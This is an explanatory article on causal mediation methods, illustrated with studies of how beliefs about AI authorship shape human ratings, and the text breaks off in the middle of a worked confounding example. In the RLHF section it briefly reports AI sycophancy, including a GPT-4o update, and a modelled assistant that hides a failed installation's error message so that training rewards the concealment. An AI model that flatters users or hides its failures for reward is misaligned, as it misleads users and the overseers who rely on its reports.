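# Causal mediation methods and the beliefs behind human ratings of AI

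## Ratings of AI and the question of what causes them

An experiment can show that one thing changes another. Causal mediation analysis is a group of statistical methods for finding the intermediate variable through which that change happens. Psychologists and political scientists use these methods on many subjects, including how people judge the output of AI systems. A rater is a person who judges such output by scoring it or choosing between two outputs. Raters respond both to the text or picture itself and to what they believe about where it came from, and it is often unclear which belief affected the rating.

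An experiment on medical advice shows the difficulty. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) had 1,050 people read the same four short exchanges from a digital health platform, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. Only the author label differed, with 350 people each seeing "human", "AI" or "human + AI". The last label was accurate for all the answers, since ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted them and a physician had edited them. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 7 for reliability, comprehensibility and empathy.

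The "human" advice scored higher on empathy than the identical "AI" advice, with d = 0.27. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so the gap was about a quarter of the usual spread between raters. The gap between "human" and "human + AI" advice was almost the same, d = 0.26. Reliability ratings followed the same pattern, but comprehensibility ratings did not differ, which is evidence that the "AI" label does not lower ratings of everything about a text. A second experiment, with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom, gave the same results, and participants were less willing to follow advice labelled as involving AI.

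Participants read the same words and were randomly assigned a label, so the label caused the gap in ratings. To explain the gap, Reis and colleagues suggest that people may associate physicians with care and respect, see AI as dehumanizing, or expect a machine to overlook what is particular about them. The experiments tested none of these explanations.

### One label, several beliefs

A rater who sees "AI" might infer that the author made no effort. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 103 responses complained of a lack of human effort and agency. If this belief lowers ratings, showing the effort behind a work should help. Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Struggle Premium*, surveyed 70 students about creative works and found that signs of effort, especially videos of the process and the time spent, improved views of the works, including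 AI-made ones. But in *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), readers estimated that short stories with a human label had taken far longer to write than stories with an AI label, yet the labels made no reliable difference to average ratings of creativity or enjoyment.

Another possible explanation is that raters believe nobody checked the text. Proof that someone spent long hours on it would do little for these raters, but it would help to have a competent person check the text and to tell raters about the check. The medical experiments offer some evidence against this explanation, at least for empathy and reliability. In the second experiment, the "human + AI" label told people that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answers, and the advice still scored below "human" advice. However, the raters may have doubted that the doctor checked the answers carefully.

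The wording of a mixed label may also matter. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared five source conditions for a commenter. Average trust was 3.69 for "human", 3.39 for "human + AI", 3.06 for "AI + human", 2.93 for "AI", and 2.83 when no source was given. In that setting, the gap between "human" and "AI" looks more like a bonus for the human label than a penalty for the AI label. A comparison of only those two labels would not show this.

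Raters may instead think the machine is incompetent, in which case the remedy is to show them a record of its accuracy or, if they are right, to build a better machine. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found a related belief among 1,276 adults, who rated a physician as less competent if told that the physician used AI. The average rating fell from 3.85 to 3.58 when the AI helped with treatment. It fell to 3.71 when the AI did only administrative work, a drop that fear of a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to explain.

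If a health service guessed wrong about which of these beliefs caused patients' ratings, it could pay doctors to review every answer when patients objected to something else, or publish accuracy figures for people who already thought the AI was accurate.

### Where the ratings go

Developers use ratings in user studies to decide whether a system is good enough. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people, after a short session with an AI system for literature reviews, how far they trusted its summaries without further human checking. Twenty-two answered 4 or 5 out of 5. If some of them wrongly believed that the software had already compared each summary with the original papers, their scores would reflect that misunderstanding, and a developer who took the scores as praise would release a tool that people trust for a bad reason.

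The same kind of error on a leaderboard affects a public ranking. Arena, the best-known leaderboard, shows users answers from two anonymous AI models side by side and lets them vote for the better one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that users had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026, and that the company's paid evaluation service for AI developers and other businesses had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which scores each AI model so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. The site counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names.

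Voters still form beliefs about models that are anonymous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remarks that a user can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. A voter who believes this might mark down a fast model whose answer was just as good, and that vote would still count towards the ranking.

The stakes are probably highest in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards what raters prefer. Lambert describes three steps:

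1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. They collect preference data, records of which of two outputs raters chose, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a score for how much raters would like it.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on problems whose answers a computer can check. It still shapes much of a model's style and manner.

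Whatever sways the raters in the second step can reach the finished model. Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily into the model, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the premise that the reward model can absorb a rater's bias and later training can amplify it. The best-studied case is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it from the comparison data to a biased reward and then to amplified sycophancy in the model. A similar problem appeared in a public release in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT's GPT‑4o model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* partly blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

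Users may like flattery without believing anything false, so sycophancy isn't a pure case of mistaken belief. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a purer case, in which an AI assistant hides the error message from a failed software installation, the rater believes that the installation worked, and training rewards the assistant for hiding the error. When raters hold a mistaken belief, a user study based on their ratings misleads its readers, and a reward model trained on those ratings can teach the AI system to produce the mistake.

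### A vocabulary for one example

In a hypothetical study, some raters see a piece of medical advice labeled "AI-generated" and others see the same advice with no label. The label weakens raters' belief that a human checked the text, and that weaker belief lowers their ratings.

The label is the *treatment*, which the experimenter varies, and the rating is the *outcome*. The belief that a human checked the text is the proposed *mediator*, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Researchers have to test whether the belief actually plays this part.

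Each rater has two *potential outcomes*: the rating they would give with the label, written Y(1), and the rating they would give without it, Y(0). Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, define the effect of the treatment on one person as the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because each rater sees the text in only one of the two conditions. The belief has two potential values as well. Here are four invented raters, with the belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and the rating from 1 to 7:

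| Rater | Belief, no label | Belief, label | Rating, no label | Rating, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 90 | 60 | 6 | 6 |

The *total effect* is the average difference the treatment makes to ratings through all routes combined, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over all raters. In the table it is 4.5 − 5.5, or −1 point. The average belief falls by 30 points, from 75 to 45.

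C and D show that these two averages are not enough to establish that the label lowered the average rating by a point because it weakened the belief. C's belief didn't change, so the label must have lowered C's rating by some other route, perhaps a guess about effort. D's belief fell by 30 points but the rating didn't change, so either the belief doesn't affect D's rating or something else offset its effect. A real experiment would reveal only half of each row, so the experimenter could not identify C and D. Splitting the total effect into an indirect effect, through the belief, and a direct effect, by all other routes, therefore takes more than two averages.

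*Randomization* means choosing by chance who sees the label. It makes the two groups alike on average in everything that came before the label, including mood, medical knowledge and opinions about AI. The difference between the groups' average ratings is therefore an unbiased estimate of the label's total effect, which means that any one experiment may be off by chance, but the estimates would average out to the true effect over many repetitions. This is why Reis and colleagues could conclude that their label affected ratings.

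The belief lacks this protection because raters form it themselves. Raters who like technology may be more likely to assume that someone checked the advice, and they may also give higher ratings to anything involving AI. Their liking for technology would then be a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Among people who saw the "AI" label in the medical experiments, those with a better opinion of AI did give higher ratings on every scale.

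Even without a confounder, a correlation between belief and rating does not show which came first. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which people judged whether 50 unlabelled pictures were made by humans or by AI, and also named a favourite. Among the 9,152 people who had judged their favourite, respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, with the person and the picture held fixed. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may infer that a human made it from how much it moves them. Some quality they perceive in the picture, such as a sense of intention, may also influence both judgments.

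The same doubt applies to a finding in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025). Raters who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic. The paper describes the suspicion as reducing the empathy they perceived, which may be right, but a cold reply could also make a rater suspect that AI was involved.

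### Features, beliefs and reported reasons

Studies of ratings address at least three questions: which features of an output change its ratings, which of the raters' beliefs change them, and whether raters can report their own reasons. Evidence on one question is easy to mistake for evidence on another.

An experimenter can measure the effect of an output's features by varying the output while telling raters the same thing about its source, and the effect of raters' beliefs by varying what they are told while keeping the output the same. The two effects can be opposite. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) combined a survey of 142 people with a laboratory study of 40. Participants trusted health information written by AI more than information from human professionals, whatever the label, but they also trusted information more when it was labelled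 as human than when it was labelled as AI. If all the texts had been correctly labelled, the two effects would have partly cancelled, and someone looking at the ratings might have concluded that neither existed.

Raters' explanations may not reveal what caused their ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 raters to compare pairs of AI responses, as they would in RLHF, and then explain their choices. In four trials per rater, the explanation page secretly showed the response the rater had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Raters missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected. One praised a swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

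Wu connects this with an older experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which subjects chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The subjects preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position.

Raters' reports may still be informative. Some of Wu's raters hadn't reported the swap but gave explanations that matched their original choice, so they had kept some trace of the real reason. The value of a report also depends on the question. A rater may well be able to answer "Do you think a human checked this text?", which is about their own belief. To answer "Is that why you gave it a 4?", they would need to know what rating they would have given with a different belief, a potential outcome they have never observed either.

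## Direct and indirect effects, and the regressions that estimate them

Raters can't report a rating they never gave, so psychologists usually ask them only what they believe, then use regression to estimate how much of the label's effect on ratings came through that belief. The classic procedure comes from *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986).

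### The regression method

Suppose that raters score a piece of medical advice from 1 to 7 and also say, from 0 to 10, how much of the work they think a human did. Half of them, chosen at random, see the label "AI-generated". Let T be the label (1 if the rater sees it, 0 if not), M the believed human share and Y the rating. The researcher fits three equations:

- M = i₁ + aT + e₁
- Y = i₂ + cT + e₂
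- Y = i₃ + c′T + bM + e₃

The i terms are constants, and the e terms stand for everything else that makes raters differ. Path a is the average change in belief that the label produces. Path b is the difference in rating that goes with one extra point of belief, among raters in the same condition. Path c is the label's total effect on the rating, and c′ is what remains of that effect once the belief is in the equation. (Baron and Kenny's own diagram uses the letter c for the direct path, which later writers call c′.)

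If the label lowers the believed human share by 3 points, and each point of believed share raises the rating by 0.2 points, then a = −3, b = 0.2, and the indirect effect is ab = −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. If the total effect c is −0.8, the direct effect c′ is −0.2, and the change in belief accounts for three-quarters of the drop in rating.

The two parts add up to the whole because the equations are linear. Putting the first equation into the third gives

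Y = (i₃ + b·i₁) + (c′ + ab)T + (b·e₁ + e₃).

The coefficient on T, c, is the total effect, so c = c′ + ab. A researcher can therefore find the indirect effect by multiplying a and b or by subtracting c′ from c.

Under Baron and Kenny's rules, a researcher may claim mediation if the label changes the belief, the label changes the rating, and the belief predicts the rating when controlling for the label. The label's coefficient should then be smaller in the regression that includes the belief than in the one that uses the label alone to predict the rating. If it falls to zero, Baron and Kenny call the mediation perfect.

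Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that the label can have an indirect effect even if its total effect is zero. For example, it could lower the advice's rating by 0.6 points by weakening the belief, and raise it by 0.6 because some raters find AI impressive. The indirect effect would then be −0.6.

Requiring a significant total effect can keep researchers from testing for mediation. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto return to an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally, presented either as a threat to public order or as a matter of free speech. The public-order version raised the importance that students attached to public order by 0.67 points, with a standard error of 0.30. It also lowered their tolerance for the Klan by 0.54 points, but with a standard error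 of 0.34, so the drop was not statistically significant. A researcher who required a significant total effect would have stopped there, without testing whether concern for public order had lowered tolerance.

### How certain is the product?

The estimates of a and b vary from sample to sample, and so does their product. An older formula, which Baron and Kenny take from the sociologist Michael Sobel, approximates the standard error of ab as √(b²sₐ² + a²s_b²), where sₐ and s_b are the standard errors of a and b. If sₐ is 0.5 and s_b is 0.08, the standard error of ab is 0.26, and the usual 95% confidence interval for ab runs from −1.11 to −0.09.

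That interval is symmetric around −0.6, but the product of two normally distributed estimates is generally skewed. Researchers now mostly use a *bootstrap* instead, which finds the spread of ab by resampling the data:

1. Draw as many raters as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some raters appear twice and others not at all. Each rater's label, belief and rating stay together.
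2. Fit the equations to this new sample and multiply a by b.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the products.

If a and b are independent and normally distributed with the standard errors above, the bootstrap interval should run from about −1.16 to −0.12, extending further below −0.6 than above it. Researchers usually treat an interval that excludes zero as evidence of an indirect effect.

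The interval reflects only chance variation in which raters were sampled. Recruiting more raters narrows it, but if b is biased, it narrows around the wrong value.

Measuring the belief poorly can also bias the estimates. Baron and Kenny warn that random error in measuring the mediator makes its effect look too small and the direct effect too large, at least when both effects run in the same direction. Suppose that only half of the variation in raters' answers within each condition reflects real differences in belief, and the rest comes from careless clicking. The regression would then estimate b as about 0.1 instead of 0.2. The indirect effect would shrink to −0.3 and the direct effect would grow to −0.5, even though the raters had reacted to the label as before.

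Another source is a confounder, such as raters' liking for technology. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) add in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* that confounding can also distort c′, so a direct coefficient near zero doesn't prove that the whole effect ran through the mediator.

### Natural and controlled effects

So far the indirect effect has been defined as the product ab, which has no clear meaning if the linear equations are wrong. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) give definitions that don't depend on any equation.

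The definitions use potential outcomes. M(1) is the belief a rater would hold with the label and M(0) the belief without it. Y(t, m) is the rating that the same person would give if the label were set to t and the belief to m. A rater who sees the label in the ordinary way gives the rating Y(1, M(1)), and one who doesn't gives Y(0, M(0)). There are three kinds of effect, each an average over all raters:

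- The *controlled direct effect*, E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)], is the effect of the label when every rater holds the same belief m.
- The *natural direct effect*, E[Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))], is the effect of the label when each rater keeps the belief they would have had in condition t.
- The *natural indirect effect*, E[Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))], is the effect of moving each rater's belief from its unlabelled to its labelled value while the label itself stays at t.

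Some authors call natural effects "pure" when t = 0 and "total" when t = 1. There is no controlled indirect effect because, as Pearl notes, an experimenter can block the path through the mediator by holding the mediator constant, but no variable can be held constant to block the direct path.

Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug. The drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. Its natural direct effect on the patient is zero, because that effect is calculated with aspirin held at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin set to a normal dose is not zero.

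A doctor who can prescribe aspirin to everyone needs the controlled direct effect. A drug manufacturer who plans to remove the headache that leads patients to take aspirin needs the natural direct effect, because patients will still take aspirin for other headaches, in varying amounts. Similarly, a health platform that wants to persuade every patient that a doctor checked the advice needs the controlled direct effect for that belief. If it wants to know how patients would react to a label that didn't change their assumptions about whether a doctor checked the advice, it needs the natural direct effect.

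The natural effects add up to the total effect, whatever the equations look like. Adding and subtracting the mixed rating Y(1, M(0)) gives

E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The terms on the right are the indirect effect with the label present and the direct effect with beliefs at their unlabelled values. Using Y(0, M(1)) as the mixed rating instead splits the total effect into the indirect effect without the label and the direct effect with beliefs at their labelled values.

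In the linear example, both splits give the same result. Each additional point of belief raises the rating by 0.2 with or without the label, so the indirect effect is −0.6 and the direct effect, natural or controlled, is −0.2.

### When the label changes how much the belief matters

Now suppose the belief is binary, so a rater either thinks a human checked the text or doesn't. Raters who think a human checked it give the advice a 5 with or without the label. The other raters score it lower, and lower still if they know a machine wrote it.

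| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from those who believe a human checked | 5 | 5 |
| Rating from those who do not | 4 | 3 |
| Share of raters who believe it | 90% | 30% |

The average rating is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9 without the label and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6 with it, so the total effect is −1.3.

The indirect effect is the change in the average rating when the share of believers falls from 90% to 30% but the ratings given by believers and non-believers stay fixed. With the unlabelled ratings, the average falls from 4.9 to 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3, so the indirect effect is −0.6. With the labelled ratings, it falls from 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 to the actual 3.6, so the indirect effect is −1.2.

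So the indirect effect is −0.6 or −1.2, and the belief "explains" 46% or 92% of the drop. The matching direct effects are −0.7 and −0.1. The controlled direct effect is 0 if every rater believes that a human checked the text and −1 if none does.

All of these figures are correct. The label and the belief *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Losing the belief lowers the rating by 1 point without the label and by 2 points with it. In Baron and Kenny's terms, the belief is a moderator as well as a mediator, because it also changes how strongly the label affects the rating.

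The drop of 1.3 has three parts. The label would lower the rating by 0.1 if it did not change beliefs, and the change in beliefs would lower it by 0.6 without the label. The remaining 0.6 appears only when the two occur together. One split counts that part as direct and the other counts it as indirect, and there is no reason in the data to prefer either.

Imai and colleagues (2011) give a formula that averages over the two conditions, which here yields an indirect effect of −0.9, or 69%. This is a reasonable summary if a paper has room for only one number, but it doesn't show how far apart the two answers are.

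Fitting the three standard equations to these raters would give yet another answer. With equal numbers in each group, the regression averages the belief's effects, 1 point without the label and 2 points with it, into a single b of 1.7. The labelled group gets more weight because beliefs vary more there. The label lowers the share of believers by 0.6, so ab is −1.02, or 78% of the total effect. That percentage depends on how much raters' beliefs happened to vary in each condition, and the regression output would give no sign of the interaction.

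Imai, Keele and Yamamoto allow for interaction by adding a term to the rating equation:

Y = i₃ + c′T + bM + kTM + e₃.

The coefficient k measures how much the label changes the belief's effect on the rating, and the indirect effect becomes a(b + kt). In the example, a is −0.6 and b and k are both 1, so the indirect effect is −0.6 when t = 0 and −1.2 when t = 1. The extra term is easy to include, and leaving it out means assuming that k is zero.

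### A rating that nobody gives

The 4.8 in the last calculation is the average of Y(1, M(0)), the rating someone would give if they saw the label but held the belief they would have had without it. No rater in the experiment is in that position. When raters see the label, we can observe only the belief they hold after seeing it, so we don't know what they would have believed otherwise.

Testing the same people twice doesn't solve the problem. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) describes the experiment that would be needed. In the rating study, the experimenter would have to record a rater's belief without the label, return the rater to exactly their earlier state, and then show the label while holding the belief at the recorded value. Raters remember what they have read, and nobody knows how to set a belief that precisely.

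The invented example avoided the difficulty because all raters with the same belief and label gave the same score, but real raters differ. Suppose instead that, with the label, the average rating would be 5 if everyone believed in the check and 3 if no one did. The 10% who doubt the check even without a label may be unusual. If they would give a labelled text 7 when they believed in the check and 1 when they didn't, the average of Y(1, M(0)) would be 4.4 instead of 4.8. If they would give 1 when they believed and 7 when they didn't, it would be 5.6.

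The indirect effect with the label present could therefore lie anywhere from −0.8 to −2.0, and the matching direct effect from −0.5 to +0.7. Values near −2.0 and +0.7 would require some raters to respond very oddly, but we can't rule that out from the averages alone. Knowing the full distribution of ratings could narrow these ranges, though usually not to a single number.

Robins and Greenland showed in 1992 that when treatment and mediator interact, even a trial that randomizes both can't separate direct from indirect effects. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, recommend that researchers report ranges of this kind where they can. Unlike a confidence interval, such a range would remain even with infinitely many raters.

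To get a single number, researchers usually assume that the belief a rater would hold in one condition is unrelated to the score the same rater would give the text in the other condition if their belief were set to any given value. This is called *cross-world independence* because the belief and the score belong to two situations that can't both happen. According to *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022), no experiment can enforce the assumption and no data can refute it.

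### Does this disqualify natural effects?

Some critics object to natural direct effects because no experiment can check them. Robins and Richardson describe a view, in the tradition of the philosopher Karl Popper, that a theory isn't scientific if it yields a figure that no experiment could show to be wrong. They also construct a case in which the usual assumptions correctly predict the result of every possible experiment on the treatment and the mediator but give the wrong natural direct effect, so a researcher could never discover the error from those experiments.

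Andrews and Didelez give a medical example. Knee replacement improves older people's quality of life, partly by letting them walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows walking in people who haven't had the operation and causes worse scars in people who have. The new joint removes the gene's effect on walking, and the scars reduce quality of life without affecting walking speed. Within each group, walking speed would look unconfounded, and an experimenter could correctly estimate the effects of the operation and of walking speed. The standard split into direct and indirect effects would still be wrong, because the same gene influences walking speed without surgery and quality of life after it.

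A rating study would have the same problem if some trait, such as a general distrust of companies, affected both what raters assumed about unlabelled advice and how much they resented a label.

On the other side, Pearl argues that people already make decisions that depend on natural effects. For example, Pearl cites a US appeals court for the principle that the question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. That is a natural direct effect, with the employee's qualifications as the mediator, and a court has to address it even though the employee has only one race.

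Pearl's other argument, as Robins and Richardson retell it, concerns a nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in smoke do not affect blood pressure. People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a smoker's exposure to those toxins but a non-smoker's blood pressure. Their heart attack rate would be the average of Y(1, M(0)), so a trial of these cigarettes could measure this supposedly unobservable quantity.

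Robins and Richardson accept the example but think it works for a reason Pearl doesn't state. In the example, smoking is split into two parts, nicotine and everything else, which a manufacturer can vary separately. In terms of those parts, the natural effect is an ordinary experimental effect. They also remark that the strict critics set a demanding standard, because many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or impractical, and real experiments also rest on untestable assumptions.

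This seems to be the most useful way to settle the matter in a particular study. If someone can describe a version of the treatment that would affect the rating without changing the belief, the natural direct effect is a prediction of that version's effect, and a later experiment can test it. For the "AI-generated" label, a candidate might be "AI-generated, with the same checks as all our advice". If raters believed it, this label would tell them that a machine wrote the text while leaving their view of the checking roughly unchanged.

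The "human + AI" label from the medical experiments wouldn't work, because mentioning the doctor may have made some people more confident that there had been a check than they would have been with no label. If nobody can think of a suitable version of the treatment, it is hard to say what the natural effect predicts.

### Alternatives that avoid the assumption

The dispute continues. In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) call both the natural effects and the assumptions behind them controversial and review several replacements. Effects defined by splitting the treatment, as in the cigarette example, are called *separable effects*.

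To define *interventional effects*, the researcher imagines giving each rater a belief drawn at random from all the beliefs in the other condition, rather than the belief that rater would have had there. This requires no cross-world assumption, but Nabi and Benkeser caution that the result may not describe how the treatment works.

Raters C and D from the earlier table of four raters show why. The label left C's belief unchanged at 60, and it lowered D's belief from 90 to 60 without changing D's rating. Suppose that C would take off a point for every 30-point fall in belief, while D's ratings never depend on belief. The label then has no indirect effect on either of them, but in a population made up equally of Cs and Ds, the interventional indirect effect is −0.25. The label lowers the average belief by 15 points, and drawing beliefs at random spreads that fall over everyone. This lowers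 the Cs' ratings by half a point on average and leaves the Ds' ratings unchanged.

Multiplying the average effect of the label on belief by the average effect of belief on ratings gives the same misleading −0.25. In an example from Imai and colleagues' 2011 article, the product even has the wrong sign. The treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, but the average indirect effect is −0.2, because a higher mediator lowers the outcome for the people whose mediator the treatment raises.

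Nabi and Benkeser propose looking for a trait, present before the study, that determines what the mediator would be in one of the conditions. Here it might be a settled habit of assuming that a human has checked whatever one reads. People with the habit would always believe in the check when there was no label, and people without it would never believe in the check, with or without a label. A researcher could then use the habit in place of the missing M(0), and might even measure it before the study. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such traits are common, and beliefs about AI seem too unsettled for this one to be very reliable.

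### What "the belief explains half the effect" can mean

If the label and the belief don't interact, and b is a sound estimate of the belief's effect on ratings, the phrase means that weakening the belief as much as the label does, but without showing the label, would produce half of the drop in ratings. It also means that showing the label while holding the belief constant would halve the drop.

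With an interaction, these become separate claims. In the yes-or-no example, weakening the belief without the label would produce 46% of the drop, while protecting the belief from the label would prevent 92% of it. If an author writes only that the belief "explains" some share of the drop, readers can't tell which effect is meant. Reporting both indirect effects in rating points would be clearer.

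If a company persuaded every rater that a human had checked the text, the label's effect on ratings would be the controlled direct effect for that belief, which neither figure measures. In the example it is 0, so the label would no longer lower ratings. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the eliminated effect, which experimenters can estimate by changing the belief themselves.

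"Half" also doesn't refer to half of the raters, or to half of each rater's reaction. Suppose that the label never makes anyone start believing in the check. Then 30% of the raters in the example don't react to the label, 60% lose the belief and drop from 5 to 3, and the 10% who doubted the check from the start drop from 4 to 3. Among the raters who lose the belief, the label's direct effect is zero as long as they keep believing and one point once they stop.

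The percentage also isn't really a share when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If a label lowers ratings by 0.6 points through the belief and raises them by 0.4 through other routes, the total effect is −0.2 and the belief "explains" 300% of it. The percentages for different beliefs can also overlap, so if one belief explains half the effect, other beliefs aren't necessarily limited to the other half. For example, raters who believe that nobody checked may infer that nobody made an effort. Separate analyses of the two beliefs could then attribute the same lost points to both.

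Percentages need even more care when raters choose between two outputs instead of scoring them. Researchers often analyse choices with odds ratios, and the identity c = c′ + ab doesn't generally hold for ratios. In a worked example from epidemiology, *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* compares a risk ratio of 2.81 before adjusting for the mediator with 2.40 after. The usual formula gives 22.8% as the share of the excess risk explained by the mediator, but the mediator's true share of the effect, measured as a difference in risk, was 32.8%.

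## Sequential ignorability: why randomizing the label is not enough

A natural indirect effect depends on ratings that nobody gives, so researchers can estimate it only by assuming something about how beliefs and ratings go together. Most mediation studies rely on *sequential ignorability*, often without naming it. In the version that Imai and colleagues set out in 2010, it has two parts, which for a labelling study we can call the label assumption and the belief assumption:

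- Label assumption: {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⫫ T | X = x
- Belief assumption: Y(t′, m) ⫫ M(t) | T = t, X = x

The symbol ⫫ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among raters with". X stands for traits the researcher measured before showing the label, such as age or opinion of AI. Both assumptions must hold for every belief m, every set of traits x, and every combination of t and t′, which can each be 0 or 1.

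The label assumption is that, among raters with the same measured traits, those who see the label are no different from the rest in the beliefs they would form or the ratings they would give. The belief assumption is that, among raters who have the same measured traits and saw the same version, beliefs are distributed as if they had been randomly assigned, so what a rater believes is unrelated to how they would rate the text if their belief were set to any particular value, with or without the label.

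A further condition, coverage, is that every kind of rater has some chance of seeing each version and some chance of holding each belief after seeing it. If no rater who sees the label believes that a human checked the text, the data contain no ratings made under that combination of label and belief.

### From the assumptions to an estimate

The missing quantity is the average of Y(1, M(0)), the rating with the label but with the belief the rater would have had without it. Imai and colleagues prove that sequential ignorability is enough to calculate it. The proof goes as follows for raters who share the same traits:

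1. Sort the raters by the belief they would hold without the label. The average we want is then a weighted average of E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m], and the weights are the shares of raters with each unlabelled belief.
2. By the label assumption, raters who didn't see the label can stand in for everyone. This gives E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, T = 0], and for these raters M(0) is the belief they actually hold.
3. By the belief assumption, their unlabelled belief is unrelated to the rating they would give with the label and belief m. We can drop it, which leaves E[Y(1, m) | T = 0].
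4. By the label assumption again, labelled raters would give the same average, E[Y(1, m) | T = 1].
5. By the belief assumption again, the labelled raters who really hold belief m are typical of all labelled raters. Their average rating, E[Y | M = m, T = 1], is in the data.

Putting the steps together and averaging over traits gives

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | T = 1, M = m, X = x] × P(M = m | T = 0, X = x) × P(X = x).

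This means combining the ratings from the labelled group with the beliefs from the unlabelled group. In the yes-or-no example from the last section, the result is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. The raters' averages alone allowed anything from 4.4 to 5.6, and the third step narrows that range to one number.

The formula does not require linear relationships, and it allows the label and the belief to interact. If the linear equations without an interaction are also correct, it reduces to the product ab. In that case, Baron and Kenny's method estimates a causal effect, provided that sequential ignorability holds.

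### What randomization secures

Randomizing the label makes the label assumption true by design, but it doesn't make the belief assumption true. Raters in each group still form their own beliefs, and whatever inclines them towards a belief may also affect their ratings.

If an experimenter could also assign beliefs at random, the results would show, without confounding, how ratings respond to the belief with and without the label. But the belief assumption is about M(t), the belief that raters would form by themselves, which can't be observed in raters whose beliefs the experimenter has set. A second experiment that randomized only the label would show how common each natural belief is, but not how the people who hold it would rate the text in the other condition. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes cross-world independence as the missing assumption that would connect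 the results of two such experiments.

*Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) concludes that researchers have to defend the belief assumption with subject-matter knowledge.

The assumptions a researcher has to defend depend partly on which causal model they accept. Nabi and Benkeser contrast two models. In Pearl's, the unexplained causes of each variable are independent of those of every other variable, and cross-world independence follows if there are no confounders. Robins's model assumes only what experiments could in principle check, so cross-world independence doesn't follow.

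Ordinary confounding is the more pressing danger for most rating studies, because it can produce an apparent indirect effect through a belief that has no influence on the ratings.

### A belief that does nothing

Let U be a rater's general liking for AI, with an average of 0. Raters say how carefully they think someone checked a piece of advice, then rate the advice. Suppose that these two equations describe what really happens:

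- Belief = 4 − T + U + noise
- Rating = 5 − 0.5T + U + noise

U and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The label lowers the belief by one point and the rating by half a point. The belief doesn't appear in the rating equation, so the true indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is −0.5.

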